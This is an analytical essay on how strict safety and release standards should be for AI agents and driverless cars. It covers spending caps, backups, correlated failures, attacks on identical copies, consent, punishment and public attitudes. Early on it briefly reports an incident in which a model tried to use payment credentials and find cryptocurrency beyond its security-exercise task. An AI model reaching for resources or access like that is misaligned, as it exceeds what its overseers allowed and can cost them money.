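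Spending money is only partly reversible. A customer can often dispute a card payment, but may never recover a transfer to a fraudster. Employers already limit this risk by capping what each employee can spend, approving suppliers in advance and requiring a second signature for large amounts. With the same controls, an agent could start making small payments once it was about as reliable as the staff who make them now.

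Agents also need a spending cap across all their copies. An employee with a daily limit of $1,000 who falls for a fake invoice can lose $1,000 that day. If 10,000 copies of an agent have the same weakness and the same individual limit, they could lose $10 million. An agent that doesn't need to buy anything shouldn't have access to payment details. During the Mythos 5 incident, the model tried to use payment credentials and find cryptocurrency, although its task was only to retrieve secret information in a security exercise.

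Changes to live systems need the highest bar, because they can affect many people before anyone notices. A company can make some of these changes reversible by keeping backups, checking that it can restore them, and letting the agent change a small part of the system first. For those changes, it can accept performance close to the human baseline, as long as it can detect mistakes while the backups are still useful. For example, if the company deletes a backup after 30 days, it can't use that backup to fix an error that takes 72 days to find.

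Restoring a backup can't undo the publication of confidential data or a false statement to the police. Being able to stop the agent in 35 seconds doesn't help if the harmful action takes one second. A person should approve each such action until the agent has shown a very low error rate on that kind of action, and should resume approvals after a major retraining. As in the model of early release, being able to correct an agent doesn't justify asking for less evidence when switching it off can't stop the harm.

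Microsoft's rule is a good default for irreversible actions. If an agent isn't sure whether it may delete a database, it should leave the database alone and ask, which will usually take someone a few minutes to answer. In an emergency, such as when an attacker is copying customers' records, waiting could also do irreversible harm. A company can prepare for this by deciding in advance what an agent may do without asking, and by choosing actions that people can reverse, such as disconnecting a server instead of wiping it.

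## Reasons for strictness that do not depend on correctability

Suppose a company sells 1,000 driverless cars that nobody can update. The argument from easy correction doesn't apply to them, yet many people would still want them to be safer than human drivers. They might worry that all the cars will fail on the same day, that pedestrians never agreed to the risk, or that nobody will go to prison if a car kills someone. People have the same worries about cars that are easy to update, which can make the argument from easy correction seem stronger than it is.

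### Identical copies fail together

In a hypothetical city, 1,000 people drive every day, each with a 1-in-1,000 daily chance of a crash. If 1,000 copies of one program replaced them, all the copies might crash on the same one day in 1,000 and none on the other days.

| | 1,000 independent drivers | 1,000 identical copies |
|---|---|---|
| Average crashes per day | 1 | 1 |
| Days without a crash | 37% | 99.9% |
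| Chance of ten or more crashes on a given day | About 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Most likely worst day in ten years | 6 crashes | 1,000 crashes |

Each passenger faces the same risk of a crash in either group, so the two groups would be equally dangerous if every crash did the same harm. But suppose each crash injures one person, local hospitals can treat 50 such patients a day, and 5% of patients die with prompt treatment and 15% without it. The human drivers' crashes would then kill about 50 people every 1,000 days. The copies' crashes, all on one day, would kill about 145, because 950 patients would have to wait. To match the human drivers' death toll, the copies would need a crash rate just over a third as high.

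This is a good reason for a stricter entry bar, and it doesn't depend on correctability. If anything, correction weakens it, because copies that nobody could fix would average between three and four such days in ten years, while a developer who removed the fault after the first day would prevent all the others, though not the first.

The argument from easy correction gets much of its appeal from the risk of shared faults, since copies that can all be repaired with one fix also have the same flaws. Someone who hears that one fix reaches 1,000 cars may also be thinking that one mistake could affect them all, which is a better reason for strictness before release.

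Real cases lie between these extremes. Human drivers aren't fully independent, since many of them crash on the first icy morning of winter, and copies of a program meet different situations on different roads. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) makes a similar point about hiring, where managers tend to share biases such as overrating attractive candidates. The paper concludes that everyone using the same algorithm is less of a problem than critics suppose. If the number of jobs is fixed, for example, a shared algorithm leaves no more people unemployed than many different ones would. That argument doesn't apply to crashes, because the number of crashes in a day isn't fixed.

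The fertiliser case is closer to the crash example. *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation* (2026) models farms that use too much or too little fertiliser at the same time because they follow the same program. The cost grows with the square of the total imbalance. Suppose each of 100 farms is equally likely to use a tonne too much or a tonne too little. If their errors are independent, they mostly cancel out, and the cost averages 100 units. If all the farms make the same error, the cost is 10,000 units, even though each farm's recommendation is equally accurate in both cases.

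A regulator could limit how many cars run the same program instead of demanding a lower crash rate. If the 1,000 cars ran 20 different programs with unrelated faults, 50 cars to each, the hospitals could usually cope with a bad day, and the death toll would fall from 145 to about 51. But programs with unrelated faults are hard to find. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes research by Nogueira and colleagues, who compared programs that twelve AI models had written for 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their faults were independent. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have with independent faults. Each extra program would also need its own repairs, so correction would take more work.

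### Attacks that work on every copy

An attacker can deliberately cause many copies of an AI agent to fail at once. Suppose it costs $1 million to find a flaw in an agent that pays bills, and the attacker can then steal $500 from each copy. The attack would lose money if 1,000 copies were in use, but it would bring in $5 million if there were 10,000. A fraudulent email can also reach 10,000 human clerks, but only some of them will fall for it, while identical agents are more likely to respond the same way.

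A good safety record is weak evidence that a car can withstand attacks. The rule of three works because ordinary traffic exposes a car to hazards more or less at random, but attackers look for the one input that makes it fail. A fleet could drive 275 million miles without a death and still have a weakness that nobody had tried to exploit. Requiring a lower crash rate wouldn't help either, since a car that crashes a tenth as often as human drivers may be just as easy to hack as one that matches their crash rate.

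The risk of attack is a reason to require a separate security test before release. The Department for Transport takes roughly this approach, leaving cyber security to other parts of the British scheme rather than the driving standard. The risk also supports a strict duty to correct flaws, because once attackers know about one, every copy of the system is exposed until the developer fixes it.

Correctability can make an attack worse. An attacker who takes over the update system for a fleet of cars can install harmful software on all of them, much as the developer would install a repair. Cars that nobody can update are safe from that attack but keep their other flaws for as long as people drive them. A developer who promises quick correction should therefore have to show that nobody else can use the update system.

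### Risk without consent

A robotaxi exposes pedestrians to risk without their consent, whereas its passengers chose to ride in it. Some philosophers think that exposing people to a serious risk can wrong them even if no harm results. If so, pedestrians may have a complaint even when every car drives perfectly.

Pedestrians don't consent to the risk from human drivers either. *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* notes that philosophers widely assume ordinary driving is a permissible way of imposing risk on others. One common defence is that people put each other at risk and share the benefits. This defence fits a robotaxi company less well, because the company can't be physically injured and some of the people its cars endanger will never ride in them.

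The complaint that nobody asked residents before putting robotaxis on their streets is strongest where the cars add to their risk. Suppose traffic on a street gives each resident a 1-in-10,000 chance of serious injury per year. If robotaxis that are twice as safe as human drivers replace half the traffic, each resident's risk falls by 25%, and it would be odd for residents to object that nobody asked them. If the robotaxis instead add 30% more traffic without replacing any, the risk rises by 15%. Residents then have a reasonable objection, even though the cars are equally safe per mile in both cases.

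Cars can also shift risk from one person to another without crashing, for instance by leaving more room for a cyclist and less for an oncoming lorry. In a representative German survey by Krügel and colleagues, participants chose driving manoeuvres that differed significantly from those that would only avoid collisions, and they were willing to accept some risk themselves to benefit other road users. This is some evidence that people would agree to a fair distribution of risk if asked. But it may be unclear on whose behalf the car takes these risks, since the passenger, the company and the city might each want it to drive differently. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, calls this the moral proxy problem.

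The lack of consent is a reason to check before release that self-driving cars won't increase the risk to any group, and to limit their numbers if they would. If the cars lower the risk to every group, the lack of consent isn't a reason to also require a margin of safety over human drivers. The same reasoning would apply to cars that nobody could update.

### Profit from the risk

People may also object to companies making money by exposing others to danger. In a survey described in UC San Diego's *Americans Don't Just Fear Driverless Cars Will Crash*, about 85% of Americans said widespread driverless cars would cause job losses in ride-hailing and delivery. Over 46% expected the cars to widen the income gap, while only about 6% expected them to narrow it.

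These are real concerns, but a higher safety standard is a poor way to address them. A taxi driver who loses work to self-driving cars loses the same income whether the cars are twice or ten times as safe as human drivers. Taxi firms and delivery companies that employ human drivers also profit from driving that puts pedestrians at risk, and nobody concludes that their drivers must be five times as safe as other people.

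Profit gives a company a reason to cut corners and present its record favourably. That justifies making the company pay for the harm it causes and having outsiders check its figures before and after release. These measures increase the burden of proof without changing how well a self-driving car has to drive.

### Nobody to punish

A drunk driver who causes a fatal crash can go to prison and may feel remorse for the rest of his life, but a driving program can't be imprisoned and, as far as anyone knows, feels nothing. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues that punishment can't have the same meaning for a machine as for a person.

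People do still blame AI systems for harm, sometimes more than they blame the humans involved. In an experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 participants read about a user who gave an AI system a harmless goal. The system chose a harmful way to reach it, causing financial losses. Participants judged the system more severely than the user on every measure, and rated its ability to foresee the outcome at 68 on average, compared with 38 for the user. However, *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) reports that some studies found people consider humans more blameworthy than machines, partly because machines seem to lack intentions.

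Whether the lack of anyone to punish calls for a stricter standard depends on what punishment is for. If its purpose is to make people drive carefully, the human crash rate already reflects its effect, because human drivers fear fines and prison. A self-driving car that matches that rate without fear is just as safe, so its lack of fear is not a reason to require it to do better.

If the purpose of punishment is to give wrongdoers what they deserve, it requires a wrongdoer. A developer who ignored a known fault is one, and courts can punish companies and sometimes their managers. If nobody was careless, the case resembles a death caused by a driver who had an unforeseeable heart attack, where the family may get compensation and an explanation but nobody deserves prison.

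Remorse is harder to replace. It matters to a victim's family partly because it assures them that the person understands what happened and won't do it again. A company can give a version of that assurance by admitting the fault, explaining it and fixing it in every car. So if nobody can feel remorse, that is a reason for a stricter duty to correct. If nobody can fix the cars, the nearest equivalent is to take them off the road.

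### How people judge machines

Psychologists have tested whether people judge machines more harshly than humans. In the largest set of experiments, reported in *How Humans Judge Machines*, Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 5,904 people in the United States to read about an action by a human or the same action by a machine. They used dozens of scenarios, with 150 to 200 people in each condition. In one scenario, an excavator accidentally digs up a grave, and in another, a warning system fails to alert a coastal town to a tsunami (Hidalgo, *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, Scientific American).

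Hidalgo and colleagues sum up their results by saying that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. Participants rated how harmful, intentional and morally wrong each action was. Wrongness depended mainly on harm for machines, and on the product of harm and intention for humans.

Suppose, for illustration, that harm and intention each range from 0 to 1, and that people score a human's action by multiplying the two and a machine's action by halving the harm. An accident with a harm of 0.8 and an intention of 0.1 scores 0.08 for a human and 0.4 for a machine. If the same harm seems deliberate, with an intention of 0.9, the human's score rises to 0.72 and the machine's stays at 0.4. Under this scoring, people judge machines more harshly than humans for accidents, but less harshly for harm that seems deliberate. Hidalgo and colleagues also found that participants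 judged humans more harshly for unfairness, such as biased hiring. People wouldn't respond this way if they wanted all machines to meet a higher standard.

A newer experiment supports the finding about accidents. In *Road Rage Against the Machine*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 259 Chinese participants a story in which a vehicle loses control and kills a pedestrian after swerving to avoid another that suddenly changed lanes. On a ten-point scale, average blame was 5.24 when a person was driving and 6.73 when the vehicle drove itself. But a difference in the questions could explain part of the gap. Participants who read about the human rated the driver alone, while the others rated the driving system and its manufacturer together, and people may well expect more of a company than of someone who had a second to react.

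Other studies found no general bias against machines. In three studies in Meier, Wylie and Laham's *Who's to Blame?* (2025), participants blamed whoever had broken a norm, whether human or machine. *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* reports more blame for driverless cars in five of six scenarios, but sharply less in the sixth, where a human driver would have been more likely to foresee the accident. *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, found among almost 5,000 respondents that people tend to blame the person when a person and a car share control.

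These results may be compatible. The accidents described in Hidalgo's and Chu's experiments start with bad luck, such as a falling tree or a sudden lane change, and people excuse a human's bad luck more readily than a machine's. They seem to care less about whether a human or a machine was responsible when one has clearly broken a rule. The experiment in *Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?* fits this pattern, since its 2,647 participants blamed driverless cars more when the story left out the details of the accident. Their judgments also depended heavily on how much effort it would have taken to prevent the accident, which is close to the burden of precaution in Hand's formula.

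### How safe people want the cars to be

People may also demand more of driverless cars because they think highly of their own driving. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) tested this in three studies.

In the first, 1,745 Americans said how much safer than the average driver a car would have to be before they would ride in it. Half answered about a self-driving car and half about a human ride-hailing driver. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than average, the lowest threshold in RAND's comparison of release policies. Participants also estimated what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and the median answer was 66%. Accurate answers would have averaged zero, because all drivers together cause the current number of accidents. The scale didn't allow answers below zero, so some overestimation was inevitable.

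The second study fixed this by asking 896 people to rank themselves among American drivers. The median participant claimed to be safer than 76% of them. In both studies, people who rated themselves more highly wanted the car to be safer.

The third study tested whether people demand more of self-driving cars because they overrate their own driving. The researchers told half of 1,925 online participants that most people overrate themselves. These participants ranked their own driving about 12 percentage points lower than the other half ranked theirs, and accepted human drivers who were less safe. But the level of safety they wanted from self-driving cars wasn't significantly lower. Across both groups, participants wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers on average, and a human driver to be safer than 68%. So overconfidence probably isn't the main reason people demand more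 of machines.

British surveys show a similar reluctance. In *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, Suraci reports how many of 1,000 people questioned in December 2024 would use a driverless car at different levels of safety.

| Safety compared with a competent and careful driver | Share willing to use the car |
|---|---|
| Slightly less safe | 3.7% |
| As safe | 36.8% |
| Slightly safer | 56.5% |
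| Much safer | About 75% |

The same people underestimated the harm caused by human drivers, guessing on average that 11,402 people had been killed or seriously injured on British roads in 2023, when the true figure was 29,711. But correcting the guess might not change their demands. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement of AI*, analysed a nationally representative American survey and found that people who worried more about dangerous driving nearby were slightly more favourable to AI driving but less enthusiastic about AI in general, and that these two effects almost cancelled out.

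Survey answers may not predict what people do. More than 60% of Americans in the UC San Diego survey said they would probably or definitely avoid riding in a driverless car, yet Waymo provided about 288,000 rides a week in California in the summer of 2026.

### Do these attitudes justify a standard?

Hidalgo and colleagues say that their book describes how people judge machines, not how they should. Some of these attitudes would make bad policy. Shariff and colleagues cite an experiment in which people preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working to one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. If both kinds of failure were equally serious, the preferred vaccine would fail 200 people in every 10,000 and the other would fail or harm about 101, so a regulator who followed that preference would let nearly twice as many people come to harm.

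People's wishes about their own journeys deserve more respect than their wishes about other people's. Suppose average drivers have 20 injury crashes per 10 million miles, a careful driver has 12, and a driverless car has 18. The careful driver would be less safe in the driverless car and can sensibly refuse to ride in it. But a pedestrian could be hit by any driver on the road, and is safer if the car replaces an average one. The careful driver's preference is a reason not to buy the car, but it doesn't justify stopping other people from using it.

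Chu and colleagues suggest that harsher judgments might sometimes be reasonable, since they could reflect healthy scepticism about an unfamiliar technology, a suitably higher standard for an advanced one, or useful pressure to improve it. Scepticism justifies asking for more evidence, and should fade as the evidence arrives. Pressure to improve supports the duty to correct. The idea that advanced technology should meet a higher standard needs its own argument, because survey evidence that people believe it doesn't make it true.

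Attitudes do predict resistance, and a safer car can't save lives if people refuse to ride in it or vote to ban it. Regulators may need to allow for this resistance, as they would for a possible backlash after a crash. But they can often reduce resistance by explaining the standard better. In workshops for the Department for Transport, people accepted the "careful and competent" benchmark more readily once they understood that it was a higher standard than the average driver meets.

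### Which kind of strictness each reason supports

| Reason | Stricter entry bar | Stricter duty to correct |
|---|---|---|
| Identical copies fail together | Yes, by limiting the harm on the worst day | Yes, because a known fault threatens every copy |
| Outsiders can exploit one flaw everywhere | Yes, as a separate security test | Yes, including protection of the update system |
| People bear the risk without consenting | Only where some group's risk would rise | Yes, if the system starts to increase a group's risk |
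| Companies profit from the risk | No, but it supports compensation and outside checks | No |
| Nobody can be punished or feel remorse | No | Yes |
| The public judges machines more harshly | No, though scepticism justifies asking for more evidence | Only as useful pressure to improve |

Requiring driverless cars to be, say, five times as safe as human drivers could miss the strongest of these concerns. If the 1,000 identical cars all crashed on one day in 5,000, they would meet that standard, but on that day the hospitals would have 950 more patients than they could treat.
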